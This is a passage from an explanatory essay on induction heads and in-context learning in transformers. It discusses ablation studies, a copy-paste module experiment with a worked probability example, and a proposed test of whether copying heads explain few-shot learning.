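Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones in every case. Sabry and Belz emphasise that this removal did the most damage in the models trained on natural text, and infer that these models depend on a few central heads while added repeats produce more redundant heads. After subtracting the effect of random removal, the pattern is less clear and reverses at 0.5 billion weights, where the difference is 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 with added repeats. A 17% improvement from removing random heads also suggests a lot of noise.

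These ablations appear to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads has little effect, probably because Sabry and Belz didn't keep function-vector heads in place. Some of their tasks also have answers the model can copy from the question. Sabry and Belz cite work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt include that work among the studies that didn't control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

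### Models with a built-in copying module

*Copy-Paste Language Models* reports an experiment that separates copying from the number of induction heads. The researchers gave transformers a module that scores every earlier position and adds up the scores of positions that hold the same token. The model then mixes two predictions:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P(token from the usual output) + λ × P(token from copying)

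At each position, the model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the copying module gets relative to the usual output. Suppose the usual output gives "drick" a probability of 0.1, the copying module gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.8. The final probability is 0.74, and the loss on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.3 nats.

Models with 1.7 billion weights and this module had four induction heads when tested on 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. Yet the models with the module copied better, especially over long distances, so counting induction heads would have ranked the models' copying ability in the wrong order. When the repeated sequence was 1,024 tokens long, an ordinary transformer had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeat, worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly.

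The module also raised average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points, with the largest gains on a test where the missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage. On a set of long few-shot prompts, it raised the accuracy of models with full attention from 20.7% to 28.3%. These results seem to support the view that better copying improves learning from context.

But the loss also fell on tokens where the model gave the copying module almost no weight. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to the module's effect on training. During training, the usual output layer compresses a signal about every token in the vocabulary into a much shorter vector, which loses over 99% of the signal's size. The copying module gives the rest of the model a second training signal, which loses less of its size.

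Two controls support their explanation. Blocking the signal from the module to the rest of the model removed most of the benefit, although the module could still copy. The module also didn't help models that read single bytes, which have a vocabulary of only 257 items, so their output layer doesn't have to compress the signal. Better copying and better performance on other tokens can therefore share a cause without one producing the other. This weakens any argument that relies on two abilities improving at the same point in training.

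### What follows for other abilities

A large gain on copyable tokens is good evidence that a model can copy. With the right ablations, it is also good evidence that particular heads do the copying. The gain helps explain why average loss falls later in a text, since the model has more earlier text to copy from. Few-shot classification also depends on copying when the labels appear in the examples. But the gain doesn't show how a model answers "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing two other countries and their capitals, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt to copy.

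A defender of the original claim can point out that it covers more than exact copying, since Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also match similar items and promote similar continuations. Feucht and colleagues argue that heads that copy whole words may matter more for in-context learning than heads that copy single tokens. If "induction" includes any search for a comparable earlier case, some function-vector heads might qualify, especially those that started as induction heads. This broader claim could be true, but good predictions of repeated names are only weak evidence for it, because exact matching is enough to produce them.

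The evidence against the claim is also limited. The largest models in these ablations had 7 billion weights, and the largest HAPAX model had 2.8 billion. Nobody has shown that a much larger model could develop the same few-shot abilities with little copying, or that any model could develop them without induction heads.

A researcher who has traced "drick" to two induction heads can test how far the explanation extends by removing those heads during three few-shot tasks: one with labels that appear in the examples, one with answers that don't, such as capitals, and one with translations. The researcher should leave the function-vector heads in place and compare each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. If accuracy falls only on the task with repeated labels, the heads contribute to few-shot learning by copying labels. If it also falls on capitals and translations,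 the researcher can patch the heads' outputs between prompts for different tasks to see whether they carry information about which task to perform.
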